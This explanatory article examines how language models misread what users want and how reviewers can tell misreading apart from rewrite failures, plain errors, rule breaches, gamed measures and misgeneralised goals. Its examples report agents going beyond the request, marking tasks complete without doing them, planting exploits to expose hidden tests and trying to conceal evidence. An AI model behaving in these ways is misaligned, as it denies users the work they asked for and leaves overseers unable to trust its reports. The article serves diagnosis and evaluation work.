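# When language models solve the wrong problem: recognising, diagnosing and preventing misread goals

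## What it means to answer correctly in form and wrongly in purpose

Goal misinterpretation is a failure in which a language model misunderstands what a user has asked for and earnestly acts on that misunderstanding. Its reply can be fluent and accurate, with correct facts and working code, but solve a problem the user did not have. Someone who inspects only the reply may well miss the fault, because it lies in the mismatch between the reply and the user's reason for asking.

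A model can misread a request's objective, scope or success conditions. The objective is what the user wants the request to achieve, as distinct from its wording. The scope is everything the work may and must touch, and the point where it should stop. A success condition is something that must be true for the work to serve the user's purpose. The words "in earnest" in the definition exclude objective gaming, where a model satisfies a measure of success without serving the purpose behind it. Query rewrite failure also needs separate treatment. In this failure, an earlier step rephrases the request and changes its meaning before the answering model receives it.

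Misreadings do more harm when the model is an agent, which acts through tools over many steps, for instance by editing files or running commands. A chatbot that misreads a question often wastes only the time the user spends reading the answer, but an agent may have changed forty files in that time. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

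### An invented example: the slow invoice export

In an invented example, a user at a small software company writes to a coding agent: "The invoice export is slow. Can you find out why before Friday's demo?" The agent finds a function that every export in the product passes through and adds caching there, so that repeating an export returns a stored copy of the earlier result. It runs the project's tests, which pass, and reports that it is done.

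| | What the user wanted | What the agent acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An explanation of the slowness | A faster system |
| Scope | The invoice export, with no edits | Every export, with edits to shared code |
| Success condition | A cause shown by measurement | Passing tests |

The user asked why. A diagnosis would let them choose what to do before Friday: repair the export, show the demo with fewer invoices, or leave the export alone and warn the audience. The agent made that choice for them and still cannot tell them the cause.

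It also made the choice for parts of the product that nobody had mentioned. If the product also exports orders and payroll, those exports now run through new code two days before a demo. Cached copies can also go out of date, so someone who corrects an invoice and exports it again could get the old total.

If the tests check only that an exported file contains the right rows and columns, they would have passed before the agent changed anything, because a slow export can still have the right contents. Passing them therefore isn't evidence of what caused the delay or how fast the export runs. The first export of any invoice is still as slow as before, because the cache has no copy of it yet, and a first export may be what the audience sees on Friday.

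To meet the request, the agent would instead run the invoice export on data like the demo's and time each step. Suppose the export takes forty seconds, and thirty-six of them go to a database query that the program repeats for every line of every invoice. The agent would then check whether the repeated query causes the delay, for instance by timing the same export with far fewer lines to see if the delay shrinks proportionally. It would report the cause and the timings, mention that a single combined query would probably fix the problem, and leave the code unchanged.

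Here the agent misread the objective, the scope and the success condition all at once, but an agent can also misread just one of them. It might find the cause by careful measurement but also upgrade the database library, which misreads only the scope. It might stay within the invoice export, edit nothing, and name a plausible culprit after reading the code without timing anything, which misreads only the success condition. Or it might repair only the invoice export and measure the improvement when the user wanted to know the cause and decide for themselves what to do, which misreads only the objective. The distinction matters because each misreading needs a different correction. An instruction to leave other exports alone would not have helped the second agent.

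The user may want a fast export by Friday, in which case a fix would serve the deeper purpose better than a report. The mention of the demo suggests that speed matters. But the agent can offer a fix in one sentence and let the user decide. An unrequested change to shared code takes that decision away and puts the demo at risk, so a guess about the deeper purpose is a better reason to offer a fix than to make one.

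The example also separates stated requirements from true ones. A stated requirement is what the instruction says: find out why the export is slow, before Friday. The true requirements are what actually has to hold for the task to succeed. The explanation has to fit the export as it will run in the demo, it has to arrive early enough for the user to act on it, and the product has to work no worse afterwards than before. The user wrote none of this down and would have thought it odd to do so. (A later section takes up the formal treatment of requirements and how a model can infer the missing ones.)

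### Why people mean more than they say

The user's second sentence is literally a question about ability, so "Yes, I can" is true but useless as an answer. No competent speaker of English would take the question that way. In the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account, hearers assume that speakers are cooperating with them by saying what is relevant, and about as much as the purpose of the conversation needs. When a remark would be pointless if taken literally, the hearer looks for a meaning that would give it a point. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature.

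The same reasoning recovers most of what the invoice request leaves out. If the user is being relevant, the demo they mention must bear on the task, so the timing matters and the demo's data probably does too. The product has several exports, and the user presumably named the invoice export because the others are not the problem. They also asked for the cause when "make it faster" would have been shorter, which suggests they want to know why the export is slow. Each inference assumes that the user chose their words for a reason, and each could be wrong. For example, the user might have named the invoice export only because it was the one they tried that morning.

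More careful writing would narrow these gaps but not close them. Meaningness, a website that discusses how people carry out instructions, argues that nobody can simply do what instructions say, "since they can't say everything". It gives the example of a recipe, which can't describe in advance how irregular slices of eggplant will flex or slip, and so how the cook will have to grip them. Whoever follows the instructions has to work out what they mean for the materials at hand. Computer programs seem to be an exception, since a computer does exactly what the program says, and the site warns against applying that picture to human activity. Users of language models write to a computer as they would to a colleague, so the warning is quite relevant to them.

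Every request leaves things out, but a request is underspecified only when a missing detail changes what the right result is. The invoice request leaves out which font to use in the report, and nobody would care. It also leaves out whether the agent may add temporary timing code to the export to measure it. Adding that code is probably harmless on a developer's own machine, but it might not be on the live system days before a demo. How much a speaker can safely leave out also depends on the hearer, so "Make coffee" is a complete instruction for someone who knows the kitchen.

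### The standard for judging a reading

An interpretation of a request is right when it matches what the user meant at the time of asking. Nobody can inspect that directly, so a judge has to ask instead how a competent, helpful colleague with the same messages, files and history would have understood the request. For the invoice request, such a colleague would investigate and report back.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the user wanted evidence for buying new servers but gave no sign of it. An agent that reported a well-measured fault in the database query would have missed the user's purpose, but no colleague would have done better without more information. The caching agent's case is different because the request included the words "find out why".

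The standard is what the user wanted when they asked, so later events do not change whether the agent misread the request. If the user writes on Thursday, "Actually, just fix it", the diagnosis delivered on Wednesday does not become a misreading. Likewise, an agent that answered a question the user had not asked still misread the request, even if the user is delighted because the demo went smoothly. The demo might have gone well only because somebody happened to run the export beforehand and fill the cache.

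### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about intent

The two developers have published rules that address much of this subject. The OpenAI wording discussed here comes from the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The first, on 18 December 2025, mainly concerned teenage users. The second, on 18 August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on reading instructions, but both refer to unspecified small edits.

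OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording, so that it doesn't read too literally. The user's history and ordinary background knowledge serve as evidence. Sometimes the user gives no instruction. A user who pastes in an error message probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix. By default, the model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask them trivial questions. If the intent is still unclear, it should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. An agent should lean towards caution to limit the irreversible consequences of a misunderstanding.

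The limits on reading instructions too liberally are stricter. The model may consider a user's long-term goals, but it must not pursue goals on its own that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. OpenAI gives the example of a user in a difficult situation with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer itself. In a more technical example, closer to the invoice case, someone asks for type annotations (labels that declare what kind of value each variable holds) on a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a probable bug, because it starts its search from zero and so returns zero for a list of positive numbers. OpenAI wants the model to add the annotations and leave the bug in place. In an interactive chat, the model should also point out the bug. If a developer has asked for only the modified code,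 the model should not mention the bug, since another program may consume the output.

In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule that agents must act within a scope of autonomy that both user and assistant understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for approval. The agent may not act outside it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and must instead report the obstacle or opportunity and ask. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that users constantly confirm trivial steps and learn to approve everything. In a post of 25 March 2026 on its approach to the document, OpenAI said it expects agents with underspecified instructions to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Under these rules, the caching agent should have measured, reported,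 and proposed the cache as an option.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes helpfulness, which should reflect care for people's deep interests and intentions, from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company released this governing document for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to laying down strict rules, because rules often don't cover unforeseen situations and do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. Reading a request too literally is a small instance of the same problem.

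Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. This matters to anyone who has to decide whether a model misread a request. Two reviewers can check a log to see whether an agent edited files outside the agreed scope. They have more room to disagree about whether it showed care for the user's intentions, although asking that question may catch failures that no scope agreement covered. Both companies also say that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so neither document is evidence of how often models read requests correctly.

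### Whose purpose counts

When a user's words and aim diverge, the model should normally follow the aim. The simplest case is a slip, such as leaving out a "not", where OpenAI tells the model to seek confirmation before any action that could cause loss or harm. Long-term aims are harder to handle. OpenAI describes a user who asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow, but who has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities. OpenAI wants the model to raise the conflict before drafting anything, rather than simply write the letter. This is in slight tension with the rules against overstepping, since the user clearly asked for a letter and may have already considered their savings. To reduce that tension, OpenAI tells the model to keep such remarks brief and, once the user understands the concern, to respect their decision even if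 it conflicts with the model's view of their long-term aims.

A business that builds a product on one of these models is another party, which OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic calls the operator. Anthropic counts itself, operators and end users as Claude's "principals", the parties the model has to navigate between when it tries to be helpful. OpenAI ranks instructions, with its own fixed rules at the top, then system-level rules that it can vary between products, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of defaults that context alone can override. The model must follow the intent of a higher-ranked instruction as well as its wording, so an assistant on a recipe service should decline a request for sports news even if the developer never mentioned sports.

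An operator's instruction can therefore make a correct reply look like a misreading. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give hints but never full solutions. A student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The tutor should reply with a question about how to turn the problem into an equation. In doing so, the model has interpreted both instructions correctly and followed the developer's, which has higher authority. A reviewer who hadn't seen the developer's instruction would wrongly record a failure.

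Within the operator's limits, the user's purpose still sets the objective. Suppose the company behind the invoice agent had switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically. OpenAI treats such a setting as one way for a product to establish scope. In its example, the user asks for a fix to a memory leak, and the changes appear directly in the editor. The invoice user, however, asked the agent to "find out why". The setting would let the agent edit code without a further click, but the user would still not have asked for any edits. If the operator had instead barred the agent from running exports on customer data, the agent might be unable to measure the delay. It should then tell the user so, ask for approval or test data, and label any cause it infers from the code alone as unproven.

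## Telling a misreading from a bad rewrite, a gamed measure or a plain error

A model can produce a wrong result without misreading the request. Other software may have altered the request before the model received it, or the model may have understood the request and made a mistake carrying it out. These problems need different fixes. Clearer wording, for example, won't help a user whose words never reach the model.

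To place a failure, a reviewer can lay out the steps between the user and the result, and compare each step with the one before it:

1. the user's words, with the conversation and files that accompanied them
2. the automatic rewrite, if the product makes one
3. the model's reading, as far as its plan and first actions reveal it
4. the work itself, such as searches, edits or purchases
5. the report to the user

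Reviewers should attribute a failure to the first step where the meaning changed. Later steps usually carry that change forward, so they look wrong even if they added no error of their own. *FARSIQA* (2025) applies the same rule to a system that answers questions about Islam from retrieved documents. It prompts a judging model to attribute each failed answer to the earliest error, such as a poor breakdown of the question or a decision to stop searching too soon. Two unrelated errors can also affect the same request, so the reviewer should fix the earlier one and run the request again.

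The rest of this section uses an invented request: "Please book me a flight to San José, Costa Rica, landing Monday evening. I'm seeing a supplier there at nine on Tuesday." The agent that receives it can search fares, buy tickets and fill in the company's travel form. A manager must approve any fare above $800.

### When the request changes before the model reads it

Search engines and question-answering products often use a small language model to turn the user's request into a better search query, because people type short or ambiguous phrases and the documents may use different words. The product searches with the new query and passes the results to the answering model, sometimes with the user's own words and sometimes with only the rewrite. In the flight example, the rewriter produces "flights San Jose Monday evening". Most of the results are for San Jose, California, and the agent books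 a well-timed flight there.

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, measured how rewriting queries affects search results. Kotte told a small model to make each query clearer and add relevant context while preserving its intent, a common instruction in commercial systems. Kotte then ran the original and rewritten queries on three standard collections and scored how well each search ranked the relevant documents in its first ten results. The average score fell by 9.0% on financial questions, rose by 5.1% on COVID-19 questions and barely changed on scientific claims. The COVID-19 collection has only 50 queries, and Kotte calls that gain marginal after correcting for multiple comparisons. With one of the search models, rewriting worsened the results for 225 of the 648 financial queries and improved them for 122.

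Some of the harmful rewrites changed the meaning. When someone asked how "taking over payments" works, a personal finance question, the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms". It also narrowed a question about the paper version of the 1099 tax form to one variant, the 1099-NEC. Other rewrites kept the meaning and lost only the wording. A question about doing your "homework" on stocks became one about "independent research", and the search then missed a document that used the homework phrase. The 9.0% fall therefore measures worse searching, not how often rewriting changes a request or how often the final answer suffers.

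Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeFair*, come closer to counting changes of meaning. They built a rewriter for short-video search in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, that uses a person's recent searches and viewing to clarify vague queries. They distinguish two faults. A hallucination adds something that neither the query nor the history supports. Intent drift adds or changes something that the history does support but that the user doesn't want at the moment. For example, a rewriter might steer a search for "crepe cake" towards recipes when the user wanted videos of people eating it. (The term has another use: Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, apply it to agents that still act on wishes the user has since withdrawn.)

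In the fourteen configurations that Ren and colleagues compared, drift affected 4.16% to 16.45% of the queries that needed rewriting, and hallucination affected 0.78% to 7.28%. Drift was more common than hallucination in every configuration, so a reviewer who checks rewrites only for invented facts will miss most of these faults. A language model made these judgements, using what each user searched for next as evidence, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.6% of 500 sampled responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest drift rate, but this may be partly because it left more of these queries unchanged than all but one of the other configurations did, and drift can occur only when a query is rewritten.

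One of their live cases closely resembles the flight example. A user who had recently searched for a particular city's education bureau typed "education account". The rewriter produced "Education Bureau video account", leaving out the city. The comparison system's top two results were videos from the right account, but none of the first six results for the rewritten query came from it. The rewrite was on topic and read naturally, but without the city it didn't identify which bureau the user wanted.

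Rewriting can also help a lot. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite What Matters*, trained a rewriter that raised a small model's average accuracy on maths problems in eleven languages from 65.2% to 73.9%. They instructed it to keep every fact, number and constraint, and rewarded it only when the answering model got the right answer, so a rewrite that changed the problem would usually earn no reward. That check requires a known answer, which few everyday requests have. The answering model also receives only the finished rewrite, so if the rewriter decides what an ambiguous name refers to, the answering model can't detect that the name was ambiguous.

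Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, studied real chatbot conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction. They had a model rewrite the prompt just before the complaint, then generated a new response from the rewritten prompt. When GPT-4o did both jobs, the new response beat the old one in 73% of cases for writing tasks and up to 87% for other types of task. But GPT-4o was also the main judge, and the original users weren't available to judge the responses. The results are therefore good evidence that rewriting produces answers that look more helpful in context, but weaker evidence that the rewriter correctly guessed what each user wanted.

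To test for a query rewrite failure, the reviewer should give the answering model the original words, keeping the model, conversation history and settings the same. Each version should be run several times because outputs vary. If the agent books Costa Rica from the original words and California from the rewrite, the rewrite is at fault. If it books California from both, the model may have misread the request, or it may still be using search results from the rewritten query. The reviewer should therefore also repeat the search with the original words.

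Whoever runs the product can reduce the risk. In Kotte's experiment, telling the model to preserve technical terms and add no new constraints cut the share of financial queries harmed by rewriting from 35.3% to 23.6%, while inviting it to expand freely raised the share to 42.4%. It's harder to predict which rewrites will do harm. Kotte's selective policy didn't reliably beat leaving every query alone, even with information that a live system wouldn't have. When WeChat uses a rewrite, it ranks videos against both the original query and the rewritten one.

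### When the original words arrive intact

Suppose the agent receives the whole request and replies with a week's itinerary, including a flight on the cheapest day, a beach hotel and a volcano tour. Even if every price and opening time is correct, the agent has misread the objective. Its first actions show this, because it searched with flexible dates and never looked for a flight that lands before the meeting.

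Suppose the agent searches for Monday evening flights to the right city but mistakes a departure time for an arrival time and buys a ticket that lands at two on Tuesday morning. This is a plain error, because the agent understood the task but carried it out wrongly. The reviewer can tell this from a misreading by asking whether more skill at what the agent was trying to do would have helped. Here it would have, since better timetable reading would have produced the right ticket. An agent that misread the request and planned a holiday would still have failed, however well it planned.

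*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes trained systems that act incompetently in new conditions from those that competently pursue the wrong goal. Measures that usually improve performance can be useless or harmful in the second case, according to the paper. Buying a stronger model to fix misreadings carries the same risk. The stronger model may well interpret requests better, but if it doesn't, it will do the wrong task more thoroughly.

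If the agent pays $950 without asking, it may have broken the approval rule despite clearly receiving it. To establish this, the reviewer has to confirm that the rule was still in the model's context at the time of purchase, that it applied, and that it had only one sensible reading. If an automatic summary of the conversation had removed the rule, the summary would be at fault, much as in a query rewrite failure. If the fare was $780 plus $170 in taxes, the agent may have honestly thought the limit excluded tax, which would be a misreading of the rule. If the agent mentions the rule in its written reasoning, that is good evidence that it received the rule. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning.

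### When the model serves the measure

The travel form has a field for the booking's status, and the company's software counts the job as done when the field reads "complete". An agent that sets the field to "complete" without buying a ticket is gaming the objective, because it satisfies the measure but leaves the user without a flight. It is also making a false completion claim, which a later section covers. Rogero traces objective gaming to training, which reinforces whatever scores well on proxies for what people want. For instance, developers use passing tests as a proxy for working code.

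In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how much can depend on the label. It was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

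| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As legitimate successes | More than 270 hours |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement, partly because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. Rogero cites an earlier METR post, from June 2025, as evidence that such behaviour was becoming more visible by then.

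METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. It is broader than objective gaming, because using a disallowed strategy may also break a rule. METR believes that the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often it sees cheating. Some attempts might therefore be honest misreadings of what the task allowed, although that's hard to believe when a model hides exploits in its submissions.

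Whether something counts as gaming also depends on the purpose of the task. Rogero describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software-engineering benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as cases of retrieving a known fix rather than working one out. Retrieval defeats the purpose of a skills test, but a user who only wants the bug fixed might be happy with it.

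Reviewers commonly test for gaming by asking the model what the user wanted, then checking whether its output serves that purpose. Suppose the user has to reach a supplier by nine on Tuesday. If the model answers "a holiday in Costa Rica", it probably misread the request. If it describes the goal correctly but has marked the form complete without buying a ticket, gaming becomes more likely. The check is worth making because it takes little effort, but the model's answer is weak evidence.

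- The model composes its answer when the reviewer asks. With the request still in front of it, a model that misread the purpose during the work may get it right on a second look, especially if the question hints that something went wrong.
- A model may hide what it did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a tendency to conceal misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.
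- A model's own account may present an exploit as ordinary work. Rogero quotes a benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving.
- A correct answer doesn't explain the failure. An agent that knew the purpose may have filled in the form by mistake after a payment failed.

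The agent's actions are better evidence. An agent that read the code behind the status field and never opened the payment page was probably working on the field. The reviewer can also change the measure and keep the purpose the same, for instance by removing the field and having a person check with the airline. If the agent now buys the ticket, the field was probably steering it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a related method on OpenAI's o3 model. As Rogero recounts, they trained copies to hold particular beliefs about what users and the grading program preferred, and then looked at conflicts between the two. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its original training progressed. (A later section takes up other evidence that models can represent an intent and not act on it.)

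### When training taught the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that works in training but is not the intended one, and then competently pursues it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first formal account and demonstrated it in video-game environments. In a well-known example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, developers reward a game-playing agent for collecting a coin and for nothing else. In training, an agent that reaches the end of the level nearly always gets the coin too, and the agent learns to head for the end. In levels where reaching the end does not also collect the coin, it still heads for the end and ignores the coin.

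The reward in this example was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress this point to distinguish the problem from specification gaming, where the designers' measure has a flaw they didn't foresee. Both can occur in the same system. More varied training reduced the problem in the 2021 experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a system to minimise its largest shortfall from the best achievable result, rather than maximise its average score. Situations where the coin is elsewhere may be too rare to affect the average much, but they produce the largest shortfall. In simple grid-world tests, methods based on this idea were less prone to the problem than standard training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

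Suppose the travel agent was trained mainly on requests for which the cheapest ticket was also the right one. It might have learned to buy the cheapest ticket, and so book the traveller to the supplier meeting on a flight that lands on Tuesday afternoon. A single record of this would look just like a misreading of the success condition. But the cause would be the agent's training, and the learned goal should reappear in other requests where the cheapest ticket is the wrong one. A reviewer needs many such requests to find this pattern, and even then may only be able to guess at the training history.

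### The decision table and its limits

| What the reviewer finds | Likely failure | San José example | Check before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrite changed a condition, and the model does well with the original words | Query rewrite failure | The rewrite drops "Costa Rica" | Repeat the search with the original words too |
| The words arrived intact, but the plan serves another aim | Misreading | The agent plans a holiday | Look for missing messages or files that would explain the plan |
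| The plan fits, but one step went wrong | Plain error | The agent confuses departure and arrival times | Correct that step alone and see if the result is right |
| A clear, applicable rule reached the model, which acted against it | Rule breach | The agent pays $950 without approval | Confirm that the rule was still in context and had one sensible reading |
| The output meets the measure but not the purpose, and the actions target the measure | Objective gaming | The agent marks the form complete without booking | Change the measure and run the request again |
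| The same wrong aim recurs across many requests | Goal misgeneralisation | The agent always buys the cheapest ticket | Use requests where the usual aim and the right one conflict |

Some failures fit more than one row. Ren and colleagues argue that rewriters drift partly because developers train them on what people go on to watch, which can favour engaging videos over what the user was looking for. A rewriter trained this way is optimised for a poor measure, and it passes a bad rewrite to the answering model. It takes the original query to repair the answer and a better training signal to repair the rewriter. Ren and colleagues added a final training stage that rewarded their rewriter only for exactly matching the user's own next query or for correctly leaving the original alone. Drift in their 2-billion-parameter model was 5.36%, compared with 16.45% in an earlier rewriter of the same size.

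When a rewrite drops the country from a request, the wrong booking can also have two causes. If the user's calendar gave the supplier's address in Costa Rica and the agent could read it, a careful agent would have noticed the conflict before buying a ticket to California. The rewrite is still the first fault, but the agent missed a chance to catch it.

The hardest case is an agent that treats passing tests as the goal. When a user asks it to repair a program, it stops once the tests pass, even though the program still fails on ordinary inputs. It may have misread the success condition, believing that the user wanted passing tests. It may have known that the program was still broken and settled for passing the tests, which would be gaming. Or training may have taught it to pursue passing tests wherever they exist. All three can produce the same edits and the same report.

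Code that recognises the test inputs and returns canned answers points towards gaming, because few people would think a user wanted that. Ordinary code that misses some inputs is much weaker evidence. The reviewer can run the task again, stating explicitly that the program must also work on inputs the tests don't cover. If the agent still writes canned answers, a misreading becomes a poor explanation. If it now repairs the program properly, the first attempt could still have been either a misreading or gaming, because the new instruction clarifies what the user wants but also warns the agent that someone may check more than the visible tests.

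## Finding misreadings in records of real use

The checks described so far start from a failure that somebody has already noticed. A company with thousands of stored conversations has to find the failures first, and it rarely has a record of what each user was trying to achieve. But the conversations do contain users' objections, such as "No, I meant the other report." Researchers can search for those objections and use them to work out what the model got wrong.

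*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions with coding agents in 1,639 repositories (where software projects keep their code). It defines misalignment as an observable breakdown between developer and agent that shows when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. This covers much more than goal misinterpretation, because developers also object to bugs, broken rules and false reports.

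### From a session to an episode

The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs using the recording tools SpecStory or Entire.io. About 12,000 took place in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,000 on the command line, mostly with Claude Code. They date from September 2024 to April 2026.

Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn eight may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn three. The model wrote a short record of each breakdown, supported by quotations with turn numbers. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong, and the researchers found two recurring mistakes when they checked 100 by hand. The model sometimes applied its own standards and counted behaviour as a breakdown when the developer hadn't complained about it. It also recorded failures that the log couldn't establish, such as an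 agent never making an edit, when the edit might just be missing from the log.

They therefore ran a second pass, in which the model judged whether the quotations supported each claim. This left 16,118 records (53.9%). In 35.68% of the rejected records, the claim was that the agent had failed to do something it might have done out of view. In another 19.60%, the claim was that the agent had misread an intention, although the developer had corrected nothing.

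Anyone who copies the method should also copy the filter's descriptions of typical mistakes. When the researchers removed them and kept only the core question, the share of records that passed rose from 56.2% to 74.0% in their test. They examined 30 of the additional records, and 27 were false.

Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine episodes (the method's precision, 95% interval 89% to 96%). To estimate how many episodes the method had missed, annotators rated its coverage of 30 sessions on a scale from 0 to 2, averaging 1.77. This rating applies only to breakdowns that the developer's messages reveal.

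The model also labelled each episode's symptom (what went wrong) and cause (why). Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes agreed on the symptom in 79% of them and on the cause in 65%. The model's labels matched the ones the researchers finally settled on for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes. The lower agreement on causes is unsurprising, because people can often see from a log what an agent did wrong but not why. In 26.85% of all episodes, the model recorded that it could not determine the cause.

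### How often the agent misread the request

The table gives the share of episodes with each symptom, leaving out a catch-all category of 0.34%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
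| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Made an error in a command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to about 130% because roughly three in ten episodes have more than one label. For example, 39.29% of the episodes in which the agent went beyond the request (overreach, covered in a later section) also involved misread intent. Together, misread intent and overreach therefore account for about 33% of episodes, rather than the 37% that adding their shares would give.

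These percentages are also shares of only the episodes in which something visibly went wrong, so 26.95% does not mean agents misread a quarter of all requests. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 such episodes per turn in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares for misread intent gives, very roughly, one visible misreading every 27 turns in editors and every 80 turns on the command line.

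In 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, the developer's request had left out something important. One developer, working on a page of trending memes, asked, "could we paginate?" The agent said it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, then built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to do so manually because the page already had infinite scroll pagination.

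Infinite scroll and numbered pages both show a long list in parts, so the agent's reading was plausible. But the developer probably expected controls for moving between pages, and better programming would not have fixed that mismatch. The developer's question was good evidence of a misunderstanding, but the agent responded by explaining its design instead of offering numbered pages.

In the other 55.90% of misread-intent episodes, the model did not label a gap in the request as the cause, so a more detailed prompt might not have prevented the misreading. This split depends on the cause labels, which makes it less certain than the overall share of misread intent.

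Tang and colleagues separate misreading the request from misreading the project. In another session, a developer pasted the error messages from a failed build. The agent claimed that the files listed in the messages didn't exist in the current project and blamed the failure on outdated settings in the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files. The agent understood that the developer wanted a working build but was wrong about why it failed, so this is a plain error in the terms of the previous section.

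### What the failures cost and who corrected them

In 90.50% of all episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in five of those it reached systems outside the project. In one, the developer said that the agent's changes to a login service had destroyed existing users' data.

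Wasted effort is hard to distinguish from minor damage. The model matched the experts' severity labels in only 64% of the test cases, the lowest figure for any label. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions, the two models' labels differed mainly on this distinction and on whether a fix was visible. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2% with either model.

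The logs show a resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of these, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. Agents may catch their own misreadings more often than the last figure suggests, because an episode enters the data only if the developer objects, and a misreading that the agent repairs before then usually isn't counted. Some problems may also have been fixed without a recorded resolution, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked.

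Failures also tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. A reviewer who finds a misreading should therefore check the neighbouring sessions.

### Why the falling share may not mean better reading

When Tang and colleagues pooled all the sessions, misread intent made up a falling share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The fall was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that agents got better at understanding requests, because it disappears when editor and command-line sessions are analysed separately. In both settings the estimated trend is slightly upward, though neither rise is statistically significant.

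A change in the mix of sessions can produce this pattern. Command-line sessions became more common in the later months, and misread intent makes up a smaller share of episodes there than in editors. Suppose the shares stayed at 28.39% in editors and 24.31% on the command line. If the command line's portion of all episodes grew from 10% to 60%, the pooled share would fall from 28.0% to 25.9% without any change in how well agents read requests in either setting.

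The number of episodes per turn also fell over the period. If misread intent kept the same share of episodes, developers were objecting to fewer misreadings per turn. This could be a real improvement, but some of the fall could again come from the growth of command-line use, because those sessions have fewer than half as many episodes per turn. The models and the tasks also changed over the same months. The data therefore don't establish whether agents became better at reading intent. The evidence about broken rules is clearer, because their share of episodes rose significantly in both settings.

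### Why pushback rates differ between reports

Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat, a growing public collection of coding-agent sessions recorded with Entire.io. Its creators' paper, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), describes a September 2026 version with almost 18,000 sessions, more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The collection links conversations to the code that developers eventually saved to the project's history (committed).

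Different sources give different figures for how often SWE-chat's users push back:

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, citing an early release | Pushback, with interruptions listed separately at 5% | 41% |
| Abstract for the 6,000-session release | Corrections, failure reports and interruptions | 44% |
| Baumann and colleagues, current version | Pushback alone | 45.7% |
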